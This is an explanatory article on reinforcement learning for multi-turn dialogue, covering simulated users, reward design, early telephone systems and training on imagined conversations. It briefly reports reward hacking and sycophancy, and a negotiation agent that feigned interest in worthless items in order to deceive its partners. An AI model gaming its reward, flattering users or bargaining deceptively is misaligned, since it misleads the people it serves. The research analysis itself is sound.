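# Reinforcement learning for multi-turn dialogue with simulated conversations and feedback from real users

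## How a conversation becomes a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. When the program is a conversational assistant, the score can depend on how a whole conversation turned out, such as whether a traveller found a trip they could afford or a pupil understood a proof. Learning this way takes many conversations. Real people are slow and expensive to recruit, and they would have to sit through the mistakes of a partly trained assistant. Developers therefore do most of the training on conversations with a computer-simulated user, then use feedback from real users to find and correct what the simulation got wrong. Developers of telephone dialogue systems were training them on simulated callers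 long before large language models existed.

Most current assistants go through a simpler kind of reinforcement learning, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a process in which a language model receives a prompt and writes one reply, a second model trained on human preferences scores the reply, and the episode ends. The next prompt comes from a fixed dataset, so the reply does not affect it. In a real conversation, the assistant's reply changes what the user writes next, and a good third turn may depend on a first turn that seemed unremarkable.

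### The parts of the problem

The formal treatment borrows its vocabulary from the general theory of sequential decisions, where the standard object is the *Markov decision process*.

| Term | Meaning in a conversation |
|---|---|
| State, $s$ | The conversation so far, plus whatever facts about the user bear on what happens next |
| Action, $a$ | The assistant's next reply |
| Transition, $P$ | The probabilities of the user's possible responses to that reply |
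| Reward, $r$ | A number scoring what happened, often arriving only at the end |
| Discount, $\gamma$ | A factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each turn of delay |
| Policy, $\pi$ | The rule, here usually a language model, that chooses the next reply from the conversation so far |
| Return, $G$ | The discounted sum of rewards from now to the end of the conversation |
| Q-function, $Q(s,a)$ | The average return after giving reply $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on |

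A *trajectory* is one whole conversation, treated as a sequence of states, replies and rewards. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return over trajectories.

In dialogue, the environment is the user, who knows things that the assistant does not, whereas a chess player can see the whole board. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, use the examples of a travel agent and a tutor. The traveller has a budget, a family and a preference for beaches or museums, and the pupil has some level of background knowledge. These facts affect how the person answers and which recommendation or explanation counts as a success, but the assistant sees only the text of the conversation.

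A decision process with such hidden facts is *partially observed*. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, write it out compactly. The state is a pair: the visible history $h_k$ at turn $k$ and the user's hidden goal $g$. The assistant chooses a reply $y_k$ from the history alone, and the user's next message then comes from the distribution

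$$P_U(x_{k+1} \mid h_k, y_k, g).$$

The assistant receives a single reward between 0 and 1 when the conversation ends. Because conversations are short, the discount is 1, so a success on the sixth turn counts as much as one on the second. The assistant does not need a separate module for guessing $g$ because, as Hong and colleagues note, a language model that conditions on the full history can infer the hidden facts implicitly.

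The basic structure stays the same across tasks, but the details vary. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), the agent speaks first, a hidden profile governs everything the user does, and the conversation ends when the user accepts or rejects an offer. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a discount factor below 1 and lets the reward depend on the customer's next message, so an immediate reaction can count as well as the final outcome. Hong and colleagues treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, while the other formulations mentioned here treat the whole reply as one action.

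### What a clarifying question is worth

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a weekend away and mentions neither money nor company. If the assistant recommends something at once, it satisfies the user 30% of the time. If it first asks about the budget and who is coming, it satisfies them 60% of the time. Success earns 1, failure earns 0, and each turn the assistant takes costs 0.05, since people dislike long exchanges. (The numbers are invented.) With no discount, the expected returns are

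- guess at once: $0.30 - 0.05 = 0.25$
- ask, then recommend: $0.60 - 2 \times 0.05 = 0.50$

Asking is worth twice as much as guessing, but a scorer who sees only the first reply would prefer the guess. The recommendation has a 30% chance of being right, whereas the question solves nothing yet and uses a turn, so its immediate reward is $-0.05$. An assistant that maximises the score of each reply separately will therefore guess every time.

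The Q-function repairs this by carrying the later success back to the earlier turn. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the state after the user has responded and $a'$ is the policy's next reply. For the question, the immediate reward is $-0.05$ and the recommendation that follows is worth $0.60 - 0.05 = 0.55$, which gives 0.50 again. The discount matters here too: if $\gamma$ fell below about 0.55, guessing would win, because the benefit of asking comes one turn late. And asking is not always right. With a cost of 0.05 per turn, a question that raises the success rate by less than five percentage points is a waste of the user's time.

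Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary preference data contain this bias. Annotators rank candidate replies after seeing only the conversation so far, and they may well prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a question that doesn't yet answer anything. Zhang and colleagues propose simulating the next turns before labelling the reply. A simulated user answers the question, the model gives its final answer, and the label depends on whether that answer was the one the user wanted, with ties going to the direct answer. On factual questions, many of them ambiguous, models trained on these labels scored 4 to 5% higher than models trained on ordinary ones on F1, a measure of overlap with the answers that different users expected. They also got better at deciding when to ask. The users in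 the evaluation were simulated too, so the result supports the labelling scheme but doesn't show how much questioning real people will tolerate. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, describe the same problem in writing documents, where a series of individually helpful replies can produce an incoherent article.

### Where the conversations come from

To estimate returns, a developer needs trajectories, and there are three ways to get them.

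*Offline training* learns from a fixed set of conversations, with no new interaction. These may be logs from real people or imagined conversations, in which a language model has written both sides. Offline training is cheap to run and exposes nobody to a half-trained assistant. However, the policy can learn only about situations in the data, and Hong and colleagues point out that a useful dataset needs coverage and diversity that are hard to achieve when users differ in hidden ways. The estimated value of a reply that never occurs in the data can also be far too high, with nothing to correct it, and a policy trained to maximize value will favor such replies. Offline methods counter this with deliberately pessimistic estimates. One such method, offline Q-learning, was used to train the travel agent and tutor on imagined conversations.

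*Interactive training* has the policy hold new conversations with a *user simulator*, a program or language model that plays the user. A *role-playing simulator* is an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a user. A *fine-tuned simulator* has been trained further on real users' messages to predict what a user would write next. With either kind, the policy learns from how the conversation continues after its own replies, including its mistakes, and can try approaches that don't appear in the logs. Generating new conversations for every round of training requires extra computation, as does using a *model judge*, a language model that scores conversations and often supplies the reward. The policy may also adapt to peculiarities of the simulator or judge and carry these habits over to conversations with people.

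*Live feedback* consists of the ratings, replies or actions of real users of a deployed system. It is the only source guaranteed to reflect how real users behave, but collecting it is slow and costly. *Towards Safe and Self-Evolving Conversational Agents* (Hakkani-Tür, 2026), a keynote at the dialogue conference SIGdial, lists this as an open problem. The signals are also hard to interpret. Lambert's examples of implicit feedback include regenerating an answer, closing the tab and writing an angry message, but a user who closes the tab could equally have given up or found what they came for. Lambert also warns that reinforcement learning is a strong optimiser and is likely to exploit a reward built from such signals. The most serious problem is that customers are exposed to the resulting behaviour when the reward is wrong.

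Papers use the word "online" both for interactive training and for learning from live feedback, so the word alone doesn't show whether any person was involved. One compromise between online training and training on fixed data is the "batch-online" setting named in the subtitle of *Iterative Policy Optimization*. Developers collect a batch of conversations with the current policy, train on it as fixed data, and then collect again.

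### From scores to a better policy

Once conversations have scores, the training algorithm must turn the scores into changes to the language model. Most of the relevant methods are *policy-gradient* methods. Lambert reduces them to one expression for the change in the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make reply $a$ more likely. The factor $\Psi$ measures how good the reply turned out to be. The update makes the reply more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of the assistant's replies and the user's responses, but the user's probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient. Training therefore requires only sampled conversations,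 not an explicit model of how people talk. The update is also computed the same way whether the user's responses come from a real person or a bad imitation.

Raw rewards make a noisy $\Psi$. If nearly every conversation about an easy request succeeds, one more success carries little information. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, and the result, the *advantage*, measures how much better a reply did than expected. Some algorithms train an extra network, a critic, to supply the expectation. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the critic and compares samples with one another. In dialogue, that means sampling a group of $G$ conversations from the same starting point, scoring each, and computing, in the form that *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives,

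$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If one of four conversations succeeds, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The success then gets an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each failure about $-0.58$. If all four succeed or all four fail, the advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. GRPO also clips the objective, which limits how much one batch can change the policy.

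The method usually gives every token in a conversation the same advantage, so a clumsy turn in a successful conversation gets reinforced along with the good ones. Wang and colleagues try to fix this by dividing the final reward among the turns. Luck also affects the reward, because two users with the same goal may phrase things differently, and one conversation may score higher than another only because its user was more forthcoming. Sampling a large group of conversations averages out some of this luck. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) draw 32 samples for each prompt in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. The need for so many samples helps explain why real people seldom play the user.

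Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a reply drawn from the policy under training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and grows large when the new policy favours replies that the reference model would almost never produce. A reply that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model contributes $\log 10$, or about 2.3. With $\lambda = 0.05$, this lowers the reward by 0.115,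 slightly more than two turns do in the travel example. GRPO normally subtracts the penalty from its objective instead of from the reward, with much the same effect. Lambert reports that the penalty remains standard in RLHF, although many developers training models to reason have switched it off. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the move is an improvement, so a small shift towards flattery that earns a lot of reward will still outweigh it.

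### Four things that go by the name of drift

A system *drifts* when its behaviour moves away from what its users need or its developers intend. Researchers use "drift" and the related term *distribution shift* (a mismatch between the conversations in training and those in use) for several problems that need different remedies.

The policy may reach conversations that are absent from its training data. Calibrated Interactive RL (Wang et al.) describes a mathematics tutor that learned from logs of expert tutoring. In use, it makes a small error on the first turn, and the pupil objects or gets confused. No log shows a tutor recovering from its own mistake, so the next reply is likely to be worse, and the errors can compound. Interactive training helps because the policy practises continuing conversations in which it has made mistakes.

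A simulator may also behave unlike real people. In an example from the same paper, an assistant proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A human author would reject it, but the simulated author accepts it with compliments, so the assistant learns that flawed edits are acceptable. The resulting difference between performance with simulated users and with real ones is called the *sim-to-real gap*. In work that Hakkani-Tür presented, simulators showed behaviour that real users rarely show and missed some that real users do show. A simple classifier, given descriptions of user behaviour, distinguished real users from simulated ones with 90 to 99% accuracy for every model tested. More training with the same simulator does not fix this problem, so the simulator has to be corrected, typically with data from real users.

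A simulator can also lose its assigned character partway through a conversation. Hakkani-Tür's group read 52 conversations between an assistant and simulators built on two small open models. Of the errors they recorded, 33% involved dropping part of the assigned goal, 23% contradicting it, and 21% stopping too early or continuing needlessly. The rest involved never mentioning part of the goal or giving one part too much weight. Such errors can make an assistant fail through no fault of its own, or succeed at a task the simulator was never assigned, and the reward will be wrong in both cases. Tracking the goal explicitly helps. With a larger model, using the tracker's judgments as a GRPO reward for the simulator raised the share of goal components it conveyed correctly from 82.7% to 91.5%. Even a simulator that follows its goal perfectly may not talk like a real customer.

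Finally, training moves behaviour towards whatever earns reward. This can lead to *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone. Typically, real quality rises with the score at first, then falls as the score keeps rising. Even perfectly realistic simulated users would not prevent this, because real people also reward things that are bad for them. The most familiar case is *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce it by giving too much weight to being supportive. A simulated user can also be sycophantic, approving of whatever the assistant produces and so training it to give wrong answers confidently.

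## Early dialogue systems trained on simulated callers and corrected by real ones

In the 1990s, designers of telephone information services wrote dialogue strategies by hand, deciding when to ask an open question and when to read an answer back for confirmation. These choices mattered because speech recognisers made many errors. Specialists disagreed about the best choices, so designers usually built a few versions, recruited callers for each, and compared the results.

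Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, treated dialogue design as an optimisation problem. The designer defines an objective covering whatever matters in the application, and describes the system as a set of states, actions and a strategy that chooses an action in each state. With some assumptions about costs and about how users respond, this becomes a Markov decision process, and a program can search for the best strategy. Levin and colleagues ran the search on a simulated user, so the system could try bad moves, such as saying goodbye in its opening turn, without affecting real callers.

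### NJFun and its 311 training calls

Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same formalism to real callers. Their system, NJFun, gave information by telephone about things to do in New Jersey. It had to find out an activity, a town and a time of day, and then search a database. They fixed the obvious decisions in advance and left two kinds open: whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or request one particular item, and whether to confirm an answer or move on.

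Singh and colleagues had to make the problem small enough to learn from the few calls that people could supply, so they reduced the conversation to seven features, including the item under discussion, the recogniser's confidence, the number of times NJFun had asked, and whether there had been trouble earlier. That left 62 possible states. In 42 of them, NJFun had a choice between two actions, which gives $2^{42}$, or about 4.4 trillion, possible strategies.

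For training, 54 AT&T employees called NJFun with up to six set tasks each, and at every choice it picked one of the two actions at random. This produced 311 complete dialogues. A dialogue earned 1 if the database query matched the task exactly and $-1$ otherwise. Singh and colleagues then estimated how callers respond simply by counting:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\text{number of times action } a \text{ in state } s \text{ led to } s'}{\text{number of times NJFun took action } a \text{ in state } s}.$$

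They put these estimates into the Bellman equation and solved for the best strategy. The strategy therefore came from a statistical model of callers, which is effectively a user simulator, although no program imitated a caller. The strategy began with an open question, moved to narrower ones if that failed, and asked for confirmation mainly when the recogniser's confidence was low.

Another 21 employees tested the learned strategy in 124 dialogues. Task completion rose from 52% to 64%, an increase just short of conventional statistical significance ($p = 0.059$). A related measure that gave credit for partly specified queries improved significantly.

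With the new version, task completion fell from 66% to 55% on each caller's first two tasks, a drop that could be chance, but rose from 46% to 69% on the later four ($p < 0.001$). Most of the training dialogues had come from people who had some practice with NJFun, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the strategy had adapted to experienced callers. Distribution shift can therefore arise even when all the data come from real people. None of the five measures of caller satisfaction changed significantly.

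Random choice is also a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues estimated how well five standard hand-designed strategies would have performed, using the training dialogues that happened to follow each one. The learned strategy beat four of them at or near the usual significance level. It did not reliably beat the fifth, which always asked open questions and confirmed the answers. Each estimate used only 5 to 15 dialogues, so none is very precise.

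### A simulated caller with an agenda

NJFun could learn from 311 calls because it had only 62 states. Later systems kept a probability for each thing the caller might have meant, which made them more robust to mishearing but much slower to train. With conventional algorithms, they needed about 100,000 dialogues, so simulators became hard to avoid.

One influential design came from the University of Cambridge. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, wanted to train a dialogue system with no recorded dialogues at all. Their simulator works with *dialogue acts*, short codes for what a turn does, such as `inform(type=pub)` or `request(phone)`. It runs as follows:

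1. The simulator draws a goal. Say the caller wants a pub that allows children and has a television, and needs its phone number.
2. It turns the goal into a stack of pending acts, the *agenda*. The three requirements go on top, the request for the phone number comes next, and a goodbye lies at the bottom.
3. When the system speaks, the simulator updates the goal and pushes any new acts onto the top of the stack. If the system has misheard and offers a French restaurant, a denial and a correction go on top.
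4. The simulator pops one or more acts off the top, and these make up the caller's next turn.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the caller says goodbye.

The stack is a simple way to keep the caller coherent. After the detour about French food, the television and the phone number are still on the stack, so the simulated caller returns to them without any special rule. The simulator can make the caller talkative by popping several acts at once, or terse by popping one at a time.

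Schatzmann and colleagues set the simulator's probabilities by hand. The policy trained on it still reached task completion rates above 90% in what they describe as an extensive study with human subjects. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* (Schatzmann, Thomson and Young, 2007) called training the simulator on real dialogues an important next step.

That good result came from a test with people. Researchers seldom ran such tests, and more often evaluated a policy on the same simulator that had trained it. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) had already shown that a strategy trained with a crude user model could look good when tested on that model and then fail with a more sophisticated one. The same problem has returned with language-model simulators. If a simulated caller always answers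 the question it has just heard, for example, training gives the policy no practice with callers who reply with another question.

### Learning from callers who press 1 or 0

In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction with human subjects*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) trained a system on live calls from the start. The system, which gave information on about 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge, began with a random policy and updated it after every call.

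To learn quickly enough, Gašić and colleagues used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method which assumes that similar situations have similar values. Each call therefore improves the estimates for situations resembling the ones that came up in it. The method also measures its own uncertainty. For every summarised state $b$ and action $a$ it gives a bell curve instead of a single value:

$$Q(b,a) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\bar Q(b,a),\, \sigma^2(b,a)\big).$$

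The system draws one value at random from each action's curve and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and a less familiar one has an estimate of 8 with a standard deviation of 4. The system chooses the less familiar action about 31% of the time. If more calls confirm the estimate of 8 and shrink its standard deviation to 1, that falls to about 8%. The more common approach occasionally takes a completely random action, even one already known to be bad, which is hard to justify when a customer is on the line.

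Over 24 days, 252 people recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk held 2,960 rated conversations with the system. Each caller had a set task and pressed 1 at the end if they believed they had completed it, or 0 if not. Success earned the system 20 points, minus one for each turn. After 680 dialogues, callers' ratings of the live-trained policy were statistically indistinguishable from their ratings of a policy trained to convergence on the Cambridge simulator. That simulator had taken several person-years to develop, so live learning saved a lot of work. Gašić and colleagues thought the simulator's close match to real callers might explain why live learning did no better.

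As the system continued learning, its performance rose and fell in a slow cycle instead of levelling off. Around the 1,500th dialogue, the callers' ratings diverged from objective task completion.

| | Random policy | Learning from live calls | Trained on the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Callers reported success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| System gave everything the task required | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
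| Callers reported success when the task was complete | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Callers reported success when the task was incomplete | 26% | 57% | 68% |

The bottom row shows that the better the system behaved, the more readily callers credited it with successes it had not achieved. Gašić and colleagues suggest that people easily spot failure when a system talks nonsense, but lose track when it behaves sensibly and then tend to rate it favourably. During live learning, the task was incomplete in roughly a third of the calls that earned the learning algorithm its 20-point success reward, sometimes because the caller had forgotten to ask for a postcode or an address.

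Wrong rewards did more harm than mishearing the caller. In simulation, success fell only a little when up to half of the caller's input contained errors, but fell much further when 30% of the rewards were wrong. Gašić and colleagues also checked 1,952 recorded calls and found that the rating agreed with full task completion in 1,362 of them. A policy retrained on those 1,362 calls did better with simulated callers than one retrained on all the calls, even with 30% less data.

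### Asking for fewer ratings

In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues (2013) used the same filter during live training, so the system learned only from calls where the rating and the objective check agreed. The filter works in an experiment, where the researcher has set the task, but a real customer's goal isn't written down anywhere, and the customer may not want to stay on the line to answer questions about the service.

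Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a model to predict the caller's rating and asked for the real one only when the prediction was uncertain. After each call, a neural network compressed the conversation into 64 numbers. They had trained this network on 8,565 earlier calls, without labels, to reconstruct each call from its compressed form. A Gaussian process then estimated the probability that the caller would report success, allowing for careless answers. If the estimate was between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asked the caller, then used the answer to improve the rating predictor and as the reward for the policy. Otherwise, it used the predicted rating as the reward. The range was wider during the first 50 calls, so the system asked more often.

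Su and colleagues compared four sources of reward, training three policies with each:

| Source of the reward | Calls rated successful, dialogues 400–500 |
|---|---|
| Ratings, discarding calls that failed the objective check | 85.0% |
| Predictor trained on 1,000 simulated dialogues | 89.0% |
| A rating after every call | 90.7% |
| A rating only when the predictor was uncertain | 91.7% |

The differences among the last three are within the noise. Selective asking needed only about 150 ratings per policy, whereas the first and third methods in the table needed one for every call. The predictor trained on simulated dialogues needed no ratings during live training, but it needed a simulator. Discarding calls meant that it took around 700 to obtain 500 usable ones. When Su and colleagues continued to 850 dialogues, there was a real difference between selective asking, at 90.9%, and asking for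 a rating after every call, at 87.1%. This was presumably because selective asking allowed for noise, which protected the policy from inconsistent raters.

The predictor often missed failures, though. Across the three policies, it skipped the question on 2,096 calls. Callers considered 204 of those calls failures, but the predictor identified only 52% of these, so nearly a hundred failed calls received the reward for success. The percentages in the table are also callers' ratings, which the 2011 experiment had found to be generous towards competent systems, so a policy rated successful on 91% of calls may well have completed fewer tasks than that.

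### Deep Dyna-Q

Selective asking reduces the number of ratings, but the policy still learns only from real conversations. In *Deep Dyna-Q*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to get more out of each conversation by also using it to train a simulator. They distrusted fixed simulators because earlier work had found a significant sim-to-real gap and the field had no agreed way to measure a simulator's quality.

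Their agent books cinema tickets. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent talks to a real user, stores the dialogue, and updates its policy by Q-learning on the stored dialogues.
2. The stored dialogues also train a *world model*, a small neural network that takes the state of the conversation and the agent's last action. It predicts the user's next dialogue act, the reward, and whether the conversation ends.
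3. The agent holds $K$ practice dialogues with the world model and updates its policy on those too.

With $K = 10$, the world model generates ten simulated dialogues for every real one. It is first trained on 280 annotated conversations between people and improves as real dialogues come in.

In their most detailed comparison, Peng and colleagues replaced the real user with a rule-based simulator, which let them repeat each experiment five times and test on 2,000 dialogues each time. The table shows how often the agent completed its task.

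| Training | After 100 "real" dialogues | After 300 |
|---|---|---|
| "Real" dialogues only | 42.6% | 64.8% |
| Ten imagined per "real" one, world model frozen | 58.8% | 64.1% |
| Ten imagined per "real" one, world model updated | 66.2% | 78.4% |
| Ten times as much "real" experience, none imagined | 79.4% | 83.6% |

Practice with a frozen world model gave the agent a good start, but the benefit was gone after 300 dialogues. Updating the world model preserved the benefit and brought the agent fairly close to one with ten times as much real experience. Peng and colleagues also found that poor imagined dialogues did little harm early in training but were likely to hurt later, so they reduced $K$ over time. Early on, the policy can learn a good deal from a rough imitation of a user, but after that it mostly learns the imitation's mistakes.

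Volunteers from Microsoft Research held 1,500 conversations with five versions of the agent. After 100 real dialogues, the version trained without imagined dialogues completed no tasks, while the version trained with ten imagined dialogues per real one completed 56%. After 150, the figures were 41% and 64%. The version without imagined dialogues still asked its questions in a fixed order. When a user answered "Which theater would you like?" by asking which theatres were available, it had no useful response and soon repeated its question.

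The gains are large, but each version was trained only twice. Peng and colleagues did not test the frozen world model with people, so the evidence that a simulator needs continual correction comes from an experiment that used simulated users in place of real ones. Researchers kept developing the approach, and *Scheduled Curiosity-Deep Dyna-Q* (2024) still uses the same three steps.

### When the policy writes its own sentences

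In the systems described so far, the policy chose from a short list of actions and a separate component put the choice into words. Zhang (2025), in *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, describes how developers moved away from this design. They first trained separate neural networks to understand the user, track the conversation, choose an action and word the reply. With pretrained language models such as GPT-2 and T5, they could then merge all four into one network and fine-tune it on example dialogues. Larger models now do the same work with far less task-specific data, often from written instructions alone.

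The merger made dialogue systems far more flexible, and it also let reinforcement learning alter the language itself. A policy that generates its own words can stop producing English, which can't happen when a policy only picks from a menu of eleven actions, even if it picks badly.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook built agents that bargained over a small pool of books, hats and balls. Each side had its own private values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so they had two copies bargain with each other and rewarded them for the points they won.

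When both copies of the agent were updated, their language diverged from human language. The agents earned points for the deal they reached, not for using English, so any string of words worked if the other copy responded to it usefully. Because both copies were changing, they could drift away from English together.

Lewis and colleagues limited this drift in two ways. They froze one copy of the model, so the learning agent negotiated with a partner that still wrote and reacted as it had learned to from the human data. They also made one supervised update on the human negotiations after every four reinforcement learning updates, which pulled the agent's wording back towards that of people. In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from a reference model serves a similar purpose. Some drift remained. Perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts what people wrote, rose from 5.47 to 5.86,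 though Lewis and colleagues note that this may partly reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019), which used the same negotiations, also reported perplexity alongside the points won, to check how human the replies still were.

Freezing the partner kept the agent's English from degrading, but it also trained the agent to beat one particular opponent. Lewis and colleagues tested the agent against that opponent and against people. They also tested a version with *rollouts*, in which the agent simulates how the negotiation might end after each candidate message and sends the most promising message.

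| Agent | Points against the frozen imitator | Deals reached | Points against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 88% | 4.7 | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 90% | 4.3 | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | 8.3 | 94% | 4.6 | 57% |

Reinforcement learning clearly succeeded against the imitator, but against people it left the agent with slightly fewer points than plain imitation, because so many negotiations collapsed. The agent with rollouts outscored its human opponents, who averaged 4.2, but only by lowering both sides' scores. Some of its tactics were dishonest, such as feigning interest in a worthless item to "concede" it later. It also tended to repeat the same demand turn after turn in slightly different words. The imitator usually gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

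## Training a travel agent and a tutor on imagined conversations

Deep Dyna-Q trained its agent on imagined dialogues, but its simulator produced only short codes, which it learned from recorded conversations. By 2023, a general-purpose language model could write a whole plausible conversation between a customer and a travel agent without seeing any examples. Hong and colleagues used this ability to train dialogue agents without collecting any human conversations.

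Hong and colleagues thought language models were better at simulating a conversation than at steering one. When a customer asked GPT-3.5 for holiday ideas, it tended to guess what they wanted instead of asking. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 write both good and bad conversations, and used reinforcement learning to work out which of the agent's moves led to success. They built a tutor that explains one of five machine-learning concepts to a pupil whose background it doesn't know, and a travel agent that recommends activities from a list of 18 to a customer whose tastes it doesn't know.

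### The imagination engine

Hong and colleagues call their data generator an *imagination engine*. It sends GPT-3.5 three kinds of prompt:

1. **Personas.** GPT-3.5 lists the kinds of people the agent might meet. For the tutor, it produced four levels of knowledge, from layman to researcher. For the travel agent, it produced an adventurer, an indecisive traveller, a budget-conscious traveller, a luxury seeker and a family planner. Combining these five with the 18 activities gives 90 possible customers.
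2. **Dialogues.** The engine picks a persona and an outcome, success or failure, and puts both into a prompt. GPT-3.5 then writes both sides of a conversation to match.
3. **Revision.** GPT-3.5 rewrites the dialogue so that the user reveals their persona only gradually, and so that their mood at the end fits the chosen outcome.

The reward is therefore set before the conversation is written, so nobody has to score the dialogue afterwards. But the reward is correct only if GPT-3.5 follows its instructions. In one example, the prompt asked for a travel agent who fails to please a budget-conscious food lover. In GPT-3.5's draft, the agent found a $150 package in Paris and the customer left happy. In the revision, every food tour is too expensive and the customer gives up.

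Revision is also meant to make the agent's questions useful. Imagined users often described themselves without being asked, so an agent trained on such dialogues would have little reason to ask about them. Revision doesn't fully fix this, and in one tutoring dialogue the revised pupil still mentions machine learning in the first message.

The revision prompts did not require factual accuracy. Both versions of that tutoring dialogue describe behaviour cloning as partly trial and error, but it is purely imitation. The dialogue still counts as a success because the imagined pupil is delighted. A tutor trained this way learns to satisfy pupils, which it can do without teaching them correctly.

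### From a dialogue to training examples

The engine produced 50,000 dialogues for each task. Hong and colleagues cut each one into tuples $(s, a, s', r)$, where $s$ is all the text so far, $a$ is the agent's next token, $s'$ is the text just before the agent's following token, and $r$ is the reward. Suppose a customer wants something to do, the agent asks "What budget?", the customer says it is small, and the agent's suggestion of street markets delights them. Treating each word as one token, this gives six tuples:

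| Agent's token, $a$ | What $s'$ adds to $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "What" | That word | 0 |
| "budget?" | That word | 0 |
| End-of-turn marker | The marker and the customer's answer | 0 |
| "Street" | That word | 0 |
| "markets" | That word | 0 |
| End-of-turn marker | The marker and the customer's delighted reply | 1 |

If the customer had disliked the suggestion, the last reward would also have been 0. The good question in the first turn gets no reward of its own.

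Hong and colleagues applied a discount of 0.99 at every token, so a later reward keeps about 65% of its value across a reply of 43 tokens but only 31% across one of 118. The training therefore favours short replies, although the reward itself doesn't depend on length.

### Implicit language Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning updates the value of an action using the best action available in the next state:

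$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Offline training needs pessimism because the maximum includes untried replies and tends to select those with inflated estimates. Suppose 100 untried replies are each truly worth 0.5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate will average about 1.0, so some mediocre reply will look certain to succeed, and the update will carry that error back to earlier turns.

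The method that Hong and colleagues chose comes from Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. It learns a second function, $V(s)$, for the value of a state, and fits it only to actions that occur in the data. The two functions minimise these losses:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\right],$$

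$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\right], \qquad u = \hat Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $\hat Q$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q$, and $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. (The 2023 paper prints the second loss without its square.) With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ would be the average value of the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.8, which makes an error count four times as much when $V$ is below an action's value as when it is above, so $V$ moves towards the values of the better actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best action in the data. The method therefore estimates the maximum "implicitly", without searching over untried replies.

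The earlier example of a weekend away shows the effect. Guessing was worth 0.25 and asking first was worth 0.50. If the agents in the data guess 70% of the time and ask 30% of the time, the average is 0.325. With $\tau = 0.8$, $V$ settles where

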